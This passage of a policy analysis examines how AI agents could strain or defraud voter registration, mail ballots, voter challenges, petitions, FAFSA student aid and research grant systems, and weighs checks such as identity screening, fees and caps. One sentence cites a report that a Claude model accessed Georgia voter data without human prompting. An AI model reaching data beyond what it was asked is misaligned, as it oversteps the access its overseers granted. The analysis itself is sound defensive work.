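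Mail ballots are more exposed because the voter doesn't have to appear in person. In many states the voter must request the ballot, and an AI agent could easily fill in the short request form. But the ballot goes to a physical address. An attacker has to collect it there or have it sent elsewhere, and hundreds of ballots going to one mailbox would look odd.

Many states also compare the signature on the return envelope with one on file. Software can imitate a signature if the attacker has a sample to copy. It's unclear how often reviewers would catch a good imitation, and stricter reviewers would reject more real voters, whose signatures change with age or illness. A Supreme Court ruling froze new federal restrictions, so they didn't settle the matter before the 2026 midterms (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Election officials played a key role in the Supreme Court battle*).

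### Why a false vote is a poor investment

A single successful benefit claim brings a fraudster money, but false votes are worth almost nothing to an attacker unless there are enough of them to change the result. If a candidate were going to lose by 2,000 votes, an attacker would need 2,001 false ones, all in the same district, before the same deadline and under different registered names. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded, that would take about 200,000 attempts and leave officials with about 198,000 failures to investigate. A ring with the same success rate against a benefit program could stop after ten payments and still keep that money.

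Real voters can also expose the fraud when they try to vote, a check that benefit programs mostly lack. If the attacker used the names of 2,000 registered voters and half of them tried to vote, 1,000 people would find that someone had already voted in their name. Even if the attacker picked people who seldom vote and only 5 percent turned up, officials would hear from about 100. When a thief claims unemployment benefits in someone's name, the victim may hear nothing until a tax form arrives.

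An attacker who invented voters would not risk complaints from real ones, but would have to register each invented voter. States must remove duplicate names from the voter list and compare it with death records. This limits an attacker to one vote per registration, and each extra registration needs another set of details that will pass the checks.

Voter lists share one gap with pandemic unemployment insurance, since each covers a single state. The Electronic Registration Information Center fills part of that gap. The Brennan Center, a voting rights and policy institute at New York University, describes it as an interstate compact that combines state and federal data to find possible errors.

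There don't seem to be any documented cases of AI agents filing false registrations or ballot requests. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a form completed by an agent looks like any other form. Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model accessed voter data without a human prompting it. Officials said there was no foul play, and accessing voter data is very different from casting a false vote.

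### Mass challenges to voters' registrations

Scale has caused much more trouble when people try to remove names from the voter list. According to NewsNation's *Mass voter challenges are on the rise*, 46 states let private citizens challenge another person's eligibility to vote. Challengers used to have some personal knowledge, typically that a relative had died, but now one person with a spreadsheet can challenge thousands of strangers.

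Georgia made mass voter challenges easier in 2021 by explicitly letting a person file unlimited challenges against voters in their own county. ProPublica examined about 100,000 challenges from 30 counties and found that six activists had filed about 89,000 of them. Roughly 11,100 succeeded. Officials removed the voter in at least 2,350 of those cases and marked the voter as "challenged" in most of the others, which can require the voter to cast a provisional ballot.

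One of the six activists started with 13 challenges in Forsyth County in March 2022. By October he was filing nearly 15,800 at once. The county board dismissed about 28,500 of his challenges together because they relied on matching the voter list with change-of-address records, a method that a federal court had disallowed. But the board had upheld five of his first 13. One of those five voters was living in a tent and working part-time jobs when the board scheduled his hearing for 9 a.m. on a workday. He didn't contest the challenge or re-register in time to vote.

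A challenger can add another name with almost no effort, but the county has to examine each one. Ms. Magazine's *A Jim Crow-Era Voter Suppression Tool Is Back* (2026), an article by a Brennan Center lawyer, reports that one organization filed 37,000 challenges in Gwinnett County, Georgia, in 2022. Between five and ten experienced staff worked on them all day, six days a week, and the county didn't remove any ineligible voters as a result. At five minutes per challenge, reviewing all of them would have taken about 3,100 hours.

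The Brennan Center campaigns against mass challenges, but its national count is the most complete available. It asked 42 state and local bodies for records and found 185,232 challenges in 2024, of which officials had accepted 5,477, or 3 percent. Both counts are minimums because many offices keep poor records, according to Kiowa County Press' *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026). An accepted challenge doesn't prove that the voter was ineligible.

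Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* argues that many challenges are also redundant. The group reviewed about 35,000 challenged records, and NewsNation reports that in 99 percent of them the challenger said the voter had moved, which election offices already check for. In 2023, Georgia contacted about 875,000 voters because they had moved or hadn't voted for several years, more than a hundred times the number successfully challenged there the next year.

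Challengers correctly reply that the rolls contain errors. ProPublica found that challenges sometimes brought corrections sooner than routine maintenance would have. Jason Frazier, who filed almost 10,000 challenges in Fulton County, told the board that he was "free labor" and wanted absentee ballots to reach the right addresses. But about 4,000 of his challenges were over supposedly invalid addresses, most of which were wrong only in the street direction, such as "SE" for "NE". Frazier called it frivolous when someone challenged his own registration on the grounds that his house, where he sells vegetables, was a business address.

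### How much AI has to do with the challenges

Schmitz and colleagues count American voter challenges as a case of flooding, but mass challenges predate chatbots. ABC News' *In Georgia, conservatives seek to have voters removed from rolls* reports that the Texas group True the Vote challenged 364,000 Georgia voters before the January 2021 Senate runoffs.

The best-known tool, EagleAI, may not use AI. The Brennan Center says that its creator, a retired doctor named Rick Richards, has given conflicting answers about whether it does. The software fills in state challenge forms in a few clicks, which ordinary programming can do.

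Richards now promotes a successor called ELLY. According to *ELLY and Psephos* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, a group that opposes mass challenges, ELLY compares voter rolls with change-of-address records, property tax data, obituaries and sites such as Zillow. Groves (2026) points out in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* that ELLY lacks the full birth dates, license numbers and Social Security numbers that an office would need to tell apart two people with the same name.

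When the elections director of Cherokee County, Georgia, tested ELLY, it flagged a board member's living wife as possibly dead and the director's husband as possibly having voted twice. She also checked 50 voters it had placed at nonresidential addresses and found those placements wrong too. Richards acknowledges the false positives but says that ELLY only points out discrepancies and that officials decide what to do about them.

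Checking the flags would take more work than this defense assumes. Suppose a county has 100,000 registered voters, 100 of whom have died since the last update. If a tool flags 95 percent of the dead and 1 percent of the living, it produces 95 correct flags and 999 false ones. Officials would have to look into all 1,094, and over 90 percent of the flagged voters would be alive.

Something like this happened on a small scale after the November 2026 midterms. A member of the Forsyth County election board used ELLY's data to challenge dozens of ballots, including four supposedly cast by dead people. *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* (Clark, Blau and Harris, 2026) found that all four voters were alive. The board rejected the challenge.

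Election offices can make similar mistakes without a challenger. The ACLU of Georgia (2026) reviewed 7,642 Fulton County voter registrations in "challenged" status. The county had flagged over 7,000 of them for "nonresidential" addresses, apparently based on tax and zoning data. In a random sample of 1,100 of those addresses, the ACLU found hundreds of houses, apartments and mixed-use buildings. The county replied that the classifications wouldn't stop any eligible resident from voting. A building's tax classification is poor evidence of whether someone lives there.

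### Checking the challenger

The voter may have to attend a hearing or send in papers, while the challenger may need only a list. Sometimes even a formal challenge is unnecessary. Campaign Legal Center quotes Richards advising activists to bring "friendly" officials coffee, donuts and about 50 cases, and to file challenges only if the officials don't act. OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024) reports that Florida's director of elections told county supervisors to take seriously a 10,000-name EagleAI list from "a concerned citizen."

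Informal lists are worrying because officials sometimes act on bad ones. In 2023, one resident of Waterford Township, Michigan, challenged the registrations of over 1,000 neighbors, and the clerk canceled them, including at least one active-duty military officer's. Protect Democracy's *Unraveling the rise of mass voter challenges* (2024) reports that most of these voters got their registrations back, but only after national news coverage and attention from the state's elections director.

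Federal law has stopped many removals. It prohibits systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election, and its process for voters who may have moved keeps them on the rolls for around four years. That delay does an eligible voter almost no harm, unlike a delay in paying benefits. But officials can remove people on individual grounds during the 90 days. The Forsyth board voted on some challenges one at a time, and lawyers disagree about whether that made them individual rather than systematic. AI agents could make this distinction much harder to apply, since they could give each of 10,000 challenges its own wording and evidence.

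A better defense is to require more evidence from challengers. Campaign Legal Center's *Frivolous Mass Challenges to Voter Eligibility Damaging to Democracy* recommends presuming that voters are eligible and copying New Hampshire, where a challenger must give "a specific source of the information or personal knowledge" for each voter. An agent can easily cite a source, but personal knowledge is harder to claim at scale, because a claim to know 37,000 voters personally would not be credible.

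A cap on challenges per person might work too, since challengers generally file under their own names. With a limit of 100 each, the six Georgia activists could have filed only 600 challenges instead of 89,000. They would have needed to recruit 884 more people to reach 89,000.

Georgia's 2024 law lists a nonresidential address as a ground for upholding a challenge to a voter's registration, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. County boards can still reject poor evidence, and soon after the law took effect, Cobb County's board dismissed 2,472 challenges that one activist had prepared with EagleAI software.

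### Petitions

Many online petitions ask for only a name, an email address and a click on a confirmation link. An agent can do all of this, so the click proves little more than that somebody controls the email account. A petition site could match names against the voter list, but the names and addresses on that list are often public. Sending each signer a code by post would be a better check, but it would lose many people who would have signed if it took only a few seconds.

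Petitions that put a candidate on the ballot get closer scrutiny, partly because rivals have a reason to read them. In June 2026 a Massachusetts commission ruled two Republican statewide candidates ineligible for the primary ballot after opponents complained of signature fraud, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *GOP statewide candidates ruled ineligible for primary ballots* (2026). The case shows the value of letting someone with a stake in the result examine the signatures, though it concerned nomination papers and so isn't evidence about AI or online petitions. A petition asking the government to do something may have no opponent with a reason to check it.

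### Proof of citizenship

The federal mail voter registration form relies on self-attestation, with applicants checking a box to say whether they are citizens. The case for documentary proof of citizenship starts from this gap, and President Trump wants Congress to require such proof. His homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said in July 2026 that hundreds of thousands of noncitizens were registered in four states, but he didn't say where the figure came from.

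Record checks have found far fewer noncitizens. At least seven states with about 35 million registered voters ran their rolls through SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration and citizenship status. Raw Story reports that the searches identified roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, about 0.01 percent, and that some of them were citizens. In Duval County, Texas, SAVE flagged three voters and was wrong about all three. The searches could also miss noncitizens whose records are incomplete, but they would have to miss the great majority for the true number to approach Mullin's.

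Requiring documents would affect many more people. The Brennan Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) estimates that at least 21 million citizens lack ready access to a passport or birth certificate. If the SAVE rate held for 200 million registered voters, about 24,000 of them would be noncitizens, or one for every 875 citizens without ready access to those documents. Many of these citizens could get the documents with enough time and money, so the rule wouldn't exclude all of them. Still, it would have to prevent a lot of harm per noncitizen to be justified.

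AI weakens the case for requiring documents if states accept copies. A birth certificate normally has no photograph, and an image of one is no harder to generate than an image of a utility bill. A request for a document would probably have stopped the noncitizens who registered by mistake, but it might not stop a determined forger. Noncitizens who register under their own names already risk prosecution and deportation for a single vote, which is a strong deterrent whatever the form asks for.

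The rules are still changing. A court barred the administration from imposing a passport requirement through the federal Election Assistance Commission, according to Waldman (2026), and the bill that would require proof nationally had stalled in the Senate by July. States are still passing their own laws. The Brennan Center (2026) counted 12 restrictive voting laws in nine states by May 1, some of which require citizenship documents or expand voter challenges. A state that wants more proof of citizenship than a checked box could search its own and federal records first, and ask for documents only from people whose citizenship it can't confirm. After the errors in Duval County, it would also need to give those people time to respond before removing anyone.

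## Student aid fraud and the checks added to stop it

Fraud rings have for years used stolen identities to enroll in American colleges and collect student aid, and prosecutors say the rings now use AI to do it. Colleges and the federal government have repeatedly added checks in response.

### Why online colleges were exposed

Students apply for federal grants and loans through the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). The government sends the money to the college, which deducts tuition and fees and refunds the rest to the student. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) explains that ghost students exist to collect this refund. Community colleges suit the scheme because most admit almost anyone and their low tuition leaves a larger refund. Online courses suit it too, because nobody expects to meet the student.

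According to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026), the thieves usually pick people who went straight from high school to work, because they have no college record and the Education Department has nothing to compare the application with. The name and Social Security number still match, since both belong to a real person.

One defendant allegedly received more than 700 refund deposits worth about $1.44 million, or roughly $2,000 each. TechSpot also mentions a person who received over $1 million through more than 300 fake student accounts, about $3,300 per account. A defendant in Nebraska, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly sent as much as 70 percent of his proceeds to two brothers in Kenya, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud*. At that rate, $1,400 of a $2,000 refund would go to the brothers.

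Student aid fraud did not require AI. A Detroit man pleaded guilty to a scheme that the US attorney summed up as "More than 1,000 fake students. A decade of fraud," according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Coursework as proof of participation

Many colleges check that a student is taking part before they release a refund. An instructor in a classroom can see who is absent, but an online instructor mostly sees logins, discussion posts and assignments. A language model can write the posts and assignments, and an AI agent may be able to submit them. Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald said "it looks like the ghost student is actually completing the class." The work doesn't have to be good, because the ghost student only needs to stay enrolled until the money arrives.

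People did this by hand before. In another Detroit case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a woman often did the coursework for the students in her scheme, which took more than $2.5 million in aid. Many of the students were enrolled in the same or similar online courses, so she could presumably reuse answers.

Participation rules probably did more to limit the size of these schemes than to prevent them. Suppose each ghost student requires ten hours of work before the refund. At $20 an hour that costs $200, easily worth paying for a $2,000 refund. But 700 ghost students would require 7,000 hours, or more than three people working full time for a year, and a language model can do most of that work.

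Checking assignments for AI-written text wouldn't solve the problem, because plenty of real students also use chatbots for their coursework, though they may be breaking the college's rules. A college could ask each new online student to talk to an instructor live. That would take a fraud ring more effort, but it would also inconvenience students who chose an online course because they work during the day.

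### California's suspect applications and its losses

Blake reports that California's 116 community colleges identified 31.4 percent of their 2024 applications as fraudulent. The colleges lost about $3 million in state money and $10 million in federal money. The College Investor reports roughly 1.2 million suspect applications, so the confirmed losses average about $11 per suspect application.

The gap between suspect applications and losses is so large mainly because a ghost student who applies must still be admitted, register for a course, get a FAFSA accepted and stay enrolled until the refund. If a typical refund is between $2,000 and $3,300, losses of $13 million represent roughly 4,000 to 6,500 refunds, or about one for every 200 to 300 suspect applications.

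A ring could still make money at that success rate if each attempt cost less than $11. Blake reports that an application used to take a person 20 to 30 minutes, while automated systems can submit one within seconds. At $20 an hour, 25 minutes of work costs about $8, and a stolen identity adds a few dollars, so a ring working by hand would roughly break even, but automation makes the same scheme profitable, with or without AI.

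Neither of California's figures is exact. The 31.4 percent depends on the colleges' own screening, which may have flagged some real students, and one stolen identity could account for several applications. The loss figure leaves out undetected ghost students, and those with convincing coursework are the hardest to detect. The College of Southern Nevada wrote off $7.4 million in one semester, according to Mwakilishi. That is more than half of California's confirmed losses for a year, although a write-off may include unpaid tuition as well as stolen aid.

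### Screening and delayed payment at the colleges

Before 2025, the federal government required less than 1 percent of students to verify their identity after filing a FAFSA, according to the U.S. Department of Education (2025). That left most of the screening to colleges, many of which lack the technology and expertise for it, Good Morning America reports. Federal Student Aid, the department office that runs the aid programs, later collected examples of colleges' anti-fraud practices in *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026).

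Some colleges ask for more documents when an application looks suspicious. The University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo ID, a live selfie, a notarized form, proof of address, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. A forger could probably fake most of these together, but the notarized form adds a further check if the notary meets the applicant.

Other colleges look at enrollment history. The University of Arizona, for example, reviews students who have enrolled at several institutions to see whether they did so just to collect refunds. This should catch a stolen identity that a ring has used repeatedly, but it won't catch the first use of a high school graduate's identity.

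Delaying payment helps if the college learns more about the student in the meantime. When aid isn't ready for the first payment date, the College of Eastern Idaho confirms attendance in every course during the first ten days before releasing funds. That stops ghost students who never log in, but not those who submit AI-written work. A delay could also give victims of identity theft time to complain, but ten days is probably too short. Thieves allegedly used the identity of Tony Rice, a Wisconsin man, to apply for about $10,000 in loans. He told ABC News that the loan started in December and he found out in January. Waiting a month would be hard on real students, who often need their refund for rent sooner.

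Nevada State University's cashier's office looks for signs of fraud before issuing refunds and holds any that look suspicious. This seems promising because a fraud ring can generate any number of essays but still has to collect the money somewhere. If dozens of students sent their refunds to the same bank account, a college could notice without asking honest students for anything. However, a ring can spread its ghost students over many colleges, and each college would see only a few of the deposits.

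### The federal identity checks of June 2025

In June 2025 the Education Department began requiring colleges to verify the identity of certain first-time applicants. Within a week it had flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in current FAFSA forms and alerted the colleges. By August, Federal Student Aid had said it would flag about 300,000 applications for the fall semester, according to Diya TV.

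A flagged student had to show identification in person or on a live video call. This improved on matching a name and number because somebody had to appear. But it applied only to students the department selected, and at least some ghost students got through. The loan in Rice's name started six months after the checks began. Kagonye reports in *How Kenyans turned US student aid into a multimillion-dollar fraud racket* that prosecutors date another alleged scheme from November 2025 to May 2026. We can't tell from these cases how much fraud the checks deterred.

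The work also fell on college staff. If checking one student takes 20 minutes, checking 300,000 takes 100,000 hours, much of it spent on students who are who they say they are.

### Screening inside the aid form

On April 26, 2026, the department moved the first check into the FAFSA. Software now scores each new applicant's risk of identity fraud as they fill in the form. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes four outcomes.

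| Risk level | What the applicant has to do | What happens to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing more | Colleges receive it as usual |
| Moderate | Nothing more | Colleges receive it with a warning and can decide whether to check |
| High | Show a government ID and take a live photo | The department accepts it if the applicant passes and rejects it otherwise |
| Highest | No photo check offered | The department rejects it |

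High-risk applicants must use a phone or tablet with a camera, though they can borrow one. They have to finish in one sitting. An applicant who can't find an ID in time can still submit the form, but the department will reject it.

Rejected applicants can go to their college's financial aid office, which checks their identity in person or on a live video call and lifts the rejection if they pass. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* bars colleges from refusing this check to anyone they have admitted or enrolled. Colleges can decline to check other applicants, but a college that admits almost everyone can't exclude many ghost students that way.

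Unlike the health insurance marketplace's document uploads, this fallback is probably harder to fake than the automated check before it, because for now a fraud ring still needs a person to appear.

But the fallback's strength varies by college. When one college clears a student, the department sends the new result to every college on the form. The others may do their own check, or rely on that result if they have no reason to suspect fraud. A busy aid office may prefer not to repeat the check, so one careless college could undermine the screening at several others.

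### Parents, outages and who pays

Most young students also have to give their parents' financial details, because family income affects how much aid they get. The tax agency sends the parents' figures directly to the FAFSA, and colleges don't have to verify them again. This data matching normally works well, but an accurate tax record can still belong to a stranger rather than the student's parent.

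The department's inspector general found this happening on a large scale. In March 2025 investigators identified 189 parent identities, each attached to at least ten students. The department flagged the students for identity checks. By June, 125 of those identities had appeared on new forms with new students, whom the department had not flagged. One identity had gone from 25 students to 62.

Investigators then looked at parents whose Social Security numbers appeared on three or more students' forms. A first round of analysis left 13,039 student identities, and investigators cleared 1,013 because the student and parent were probably related. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data* (2026) concluded that the remaining 12,026 students had no likely connection to the 1,991 parents on their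 forms. The potential loss was almost $3.5 million, or about $290 per student identity.

The inspector general published this advisory in February 2026, but its data cover forms filed by early June 2025, so it doesn't test the later checks. The newer screening may catch many of these ghost students through their own details. However, only the student ever has to confirm their identity, and the software scores the form when the student finishes their part, which may be before the parent has entered anything. Parents do need their own online account. Federal Student Aid's *Key Facts About Your StudentAid.gov Account* says the Social Security Administration normally verifies the details, but a stolen name and number would pass that check too.

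Counting how many students list the same parent would be a cheap extra control. A family might have three children in college at once, but a parent listed for 25 students would warrant a phone call. The department would need to flag the parent's number as well as the students' numbers, so that a fraud ring couldn't keep using it with new names.

The screening also doesn't run when the system is down. The department then lets the form through with a code indicating that the risk wasn't evaluated, and colleges don't have to act on it. The department expects this to be rare. Letting students apply during an outage seems reasonable, since they could lose a semester by missing a deadline, but the department could screen those forms later. It currently re-evaluates them only if the student submits a correction.

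A college that pays federal aid to a ghost student must return the money, even if the department never flagged the application. This gives colleges a strong reason to look for fraud, and they can see coursework and refund requests that the department can't. But it also gives them a reason to be too strict, because missing a ghost student may cost a college thousands of dollars, while losing a real student who gives up after a third request for documents may cost it only some tuition.

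### What the $1 billion counts

In December 2025 the department announced that it had prevented more than $1 billion in student aid fraud since January. It credited the new identity checks but didn't explain how it calculated the figure. The announcement also praised the Trump administration and blamed the previous one, so it wasn't a neutral assessment of the department's work.

A sensible estimate would be

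*prevented loss* = *N* × *f* × *s* × *B*

where *N* is the number of applications the checks stopped, *f* is the share that were false, *s* is the share of false ones that would otherwise have been paid, and *B* is the average payment. Since *B* here is what the government pays, it includes any tuition the college deducts.

If the checks stopped all 300,000 applications that the department planned to flag for fall 2025, they would have had to save about $3,300 per application to reach $1 billion. That is what the more lucrative of the two sets of fake accounts above collected in refunds. With payments of that size, the savings would reach $1 billion only if every flagged application was fraudulent and would have succeeded without the checks. If each ghost student would have received $10,000, the checks would need to have stopped only 100,000 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded.

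The inspector general's figures suggest a total much lower than $1 billion. In a year when few students had to verify their identity, the average loss was about $290 per suspect student, including the many who received nothing. At that rate, stopping 300,000 false applications would save about $87 million. The comparison is rough because the inspector general looked at one kind of fraud, and other kinds may yield more money. Still, the $1 billion probably includes a lot of aid that thieves would not have received.

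Confirmed losses are also far below $1 billion a year. The department said in the same announcement that it had found nearly $90 million in fraudulent payments, including over $30 million to dead people. An official in the inspector general's office put known ghost student fraud at more than $350 million over five years, according to The Week's *'Ghost students' are stealing millions in student aid*. That is about $70 million a year. Undetected fraud would raise the total, and attempts may have grown quickly in 2025, but they would have had to grow enormously to reach $1 billion a year.

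When the U.S. Department of Education launched the real-time screening in April 2026, it estimated that its efforts would save over $1 billion during the current FAFSA cycle. That matches the size of its earlier claim, but a forecast can't be evidence that the earlier figure was right. In June, The College Fix's *Trump admin caught $150 million in fraudulent student loans in past months* (2026) reported a smaller amount over a shorter period.

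Any count of stopped applications may also include real students. If someone doesn't respond to an identity check, the department can't easily tell whether a fraud ring has abandoned a stolen identity or a student has given up on college, so both would look like prevented fraud.

### Results by autumn 2026

On October 29, 2026, the Justice Department announced its first charges in Operation Ghostbusters, a nationwide investigation. ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026) reports that the five defendants are accused of schemes to take a combined $2.9 million. The headline of allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) put the alleged fraud at $200 million, about 70 times as much. Investigators had also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency. In early December, McClallen's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reported that Kenya had arrested five people over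 an alleged $1.8 million.

Investigators found these schemes partly by looking for patterns across many applications, which no single college could have done. They also got lucky in the Nebraska case, where the defendant's roommate turned him in after the defendant allegedly tried to recruit him.

At the October press conference, officials said the Education Department had identified over 830,000 potentially fraudulent aid accounts. According to TechSpot, the Justice Department estimated losses close to $130 million if every account turned out to belong to a ghost student. The FBI had identified about $32 million in losses so far. By November, ABC News was reporting that 830,000 fraudulent accounts had been used to steal more than $130 million, apparently presenting an upper estimate as a confirmed loss. Even the higher figure comes to only about $157 per account, which suggests that most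 of the accounts never received any aid.

It's much harder to find out how many real students the new screening has stopped. In May 2026 the department finished screening forms filed before the launch and selected about 300,000 for further checks. SchoolHouse Connection's *I've Been Selected for Financial Aid ID Verification* warns students that they must complete any new check even if they have already accepted an aid offer. The department says it suspects that the vast majority of the applications it rejects are fraudulent, but it hasn't published a count of mistakes. *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue*, a notice from NASFAA, the association of financial aid administrators, suggests that the department has made some.

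The department could use records it already keeps to estimate how many rejections were wrong. It assigns one code when a high-risk applicant passes the photo check and another when a college lifts a rejection. For example, if the department rejected 100,000 applications and colleges cleared 8,000 of them, about 8 percent of the rejections were probably wrong. The actual figure could be higher because some real students never contact their college, or lower if some of the 8,000 were impostors who fooled the staff. Checking a random sample of rejected applicants would help determine the true share.

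Congress may make the screening permanent. The House passed the No Aid for Ghost Students Act 249 to 172 on June 10, 2026, but it had not become law by the end of November. Blake reports that the bill would require the department to screen every FAFSA for identity fraud. Colleges would then have to verify each flagged applicant in person or on a live video call before paying any aid.

The bill would be stricter than the current system, which lets high-risk applicants through if they pass the automated photo check. It would protect against fraud rings that can fool that check, but real students who can now verify their identity on a phone in a few minutes might have to wait for an appointment. The bill would be easier to assess if the department first published how many applicants pass the photo check and how many of those later turn out to be ghost students.

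## Do delays, fees and application limits still ration demand?

The checks on student aid are meant to establish who is applying, while delays, fees and application limits are mostly meant to keep applications to a number an office can handle. Many offices also depend on the tedium of applying to deter people, though nobody planned it that way.

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must accept to qualify for a benefit, even though the burden itself does nobody any good. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another would gain only 10. An ordeal that reduces well-being by 11 units deters the second person but not the first, so the office doesn't have to work out who needs the money more.

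This works only if people differ enough in what they stand to gain, or if the hurdle burdens impostors much more than the people the program is for. Even without AI, making a hurdle harder may not help much. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a field experiment with a cash transfer program in Indonesia, found that ordeals can get people to sort themselves, but estimated that waits would have to rise a lot, for example by tripling to nine hours or more, before the sorting detectably improved.

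### When effort costs almost nothing

Suppose a service is worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 people and $100 to each of another 9,000. Filling in the form by hand takes $110 worth of time and effort.

| What applying takes | Cost to each applicant | Applicants who would gain $1,000 | Applicants who would gain $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form, by hand | $110 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The form, with an AI agent | $2 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
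| The form, with an AI agent, and a $110 fee | $112 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the second row, the form hasn't changed, but the office gets ten times as many applications. If it can handle only 2,000 of them and picks at random, it will serve about 200 of the people with the most to gain and 1,800 of the others.

The fee still works because using an agent doesn't reduce it. The office also collects $110,000, whereas the effort in the first row was wasted. Like the $20 office visit in the earlier example, a fee deters fraud rings because they have to pay it again for every failed attempt.

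$110 is a much bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. *Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2020) describes a clinic that could either charge for appointments or let a line form. If it charged, it would fill up with patients who could afford to pay. If a line formed, the mildly ill would stay home and people who put a high value on their time would pay for faster care elsewhere, leaving the patients the clinic most wants to serve. An agent that can hold anyone's place in an online queue would undo that sorting, and the obvious replacement is a fee, which favors people with money. Schmitz and colleagues also note that many jurisdictions prohibit charging people to apply for welfare benefits.

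A cap on applications per person also still works, but it has less effect. Everyone in the table applies once, so a limit of one each would change nothing. If agents made it easy for each person to file five requests, the limit would keep the total at 10,000 instead of 50,000. A cap can also improve the quality of applications, since a researcher with ten ideas and six slots will presumably drop the weakest four.

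### Waiting as a hurdle and as time to check

A waiting period can deter people from applying, or it can give an office time to check an application before it pays. AI agents mostly undermine the deterrent effect.

Zeckhauser distinguishes between waiting in an office to be seen and waiting weeks for an appointment. Sitting in a waiting room still takes a person's time, but an agent can stay on hold or watch an online queue. A wait of weeks discourages people whose problem goes away. In Canada, the average wait was 39 weeks for orthopedic surgery and 3.8 weeks for cancer treatment. Zeckhauser finds this unsurprising because bad backs often get better on their own and cancers usually don't. But if an agent can keep a person's place in the queue with no effort on their part, they have less reason to drop out when they no longer need the appointment.

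A delay costs a fraud ring very little. If the ring could earn 20 percent a year on its money elsewhere, waiting 30 days for a $1,000 payment costs it about $16. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, that is 16 cents per attempt. A family waiting for the same $1,000 may have to borrow for rent, so a delay meant to deter fraud is much harder on honest applicants than on the ring.

A delay can still help a lot by giving the program time to check applications against new information, such as an employer's reply or a complaint from a victim of identity theft. In the earlier example, the ring spends $4 per attempt, succeeds 1 percent of the time and makes an average profit of $6 per attempt. If the new information exposes 60 percent of the false applications that would otherwise have been approved, the ring only breaks even.

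The right length for a delay depends on when the information arrives. If employers report wages every three months, a two-week wait won't reveal a job that started last week. Someone also has to check the records, or the delay achieves nothing. Payment should come after that check, but in 2024 the health insurance marketplace paid for all of the coverage of GAO's four fictitious applicants before their documents were due.

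Good evidence on how well delaying payment works is hard to find. An unpaid first week of unemployment benefits could deter claims or leave time for checks, but no published test seems to separate the two effects or measure how much fraud a delay prevents. The same is true of paying in stages. Colleges that delay student aid until they confirm attendance are a close parallel, but they haven't published a comparison with colleges that pay at once.

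### More applications for the same number of grants

Research grants are a good case for studying what happens when effort stops limiting demand. Proposals used to take weeks to write, funders count them carefully, and nearly all applicants are real researchers.

Twelve funders in six countries reported that applications rose by 17 percent between 2022 and 2024 and by 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from RoRI, an institute that studies how research is funded. This implies growth of about 34 percent between 2024 and 2025. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures, think AI has played a significant part. But the increases ranged from 14 percent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 percent for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Applicants to both can use the same chatbots, so AI alone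 can't easily explain such a large difference.

The EU fellowships have grown the most dramatically.

| Call | Applications | Fellowships awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,360 | About 1,700 | 16.4% |
| 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% |
| 2026 | 21,627 | Not yet decided | |

The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025) gives the application figures for 2024 and 2025, and its *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) gives the number of awards for 2025. The 2026 application total comes from the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *European Commission*, which reposts an official announcement. The number of awards for 2024 is estimated from the success rate. Awards barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so nearly all of the fall in the success rate came from the extra applications. The 2026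 rate would be about 7.4 percent if the number of awards stayed at 1,610, but the Commission has since added some money.

Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that the Commission attributes the 2025 increase in applications to researchers based outside the EU. *Rethinking the future of research funding*, from the British medical research charity Wellcome, describes a meeting in early 2026 at which every funder present, public or private, reported increases of 50 to 100 percent in its latest funding period. Wellcome lists financial pressure on universities and the loss of other grants among the causes. It thinks AI is probably adding to the numbers but says there is "no definitive evidence" of this. Denmark's science minister, however, blamed AI in Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use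 of generative AI tools*, which also reports success rates as low as 2 percent for some EU calls.

Falling success rates can also mislead. The share of established investigators who won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, fell from 27 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* attributes part of the wider decline to a new policy of paying for multiyear grants up front, which left less money for new ones.

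### Caps, reapplication bans and lotteries

In a notice dated July 30, 2025, NIH (2025) limited each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year. It said that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, and that such numbers could unfairly strain its review process. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants.

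According to NIH, relatively few investigators had been averaging more than six applications a year, so the cap stops extreme cases but does little to limit a general rise. Suppose 9,900 investigators submit 15,000 applications in a year and another 100 submit ten each. A limit of six would remove 400 of the 16,000 applications, or 2.5 percent. If agents then led all 10,000 investigators to submit six each, NIH would receive 60,000.

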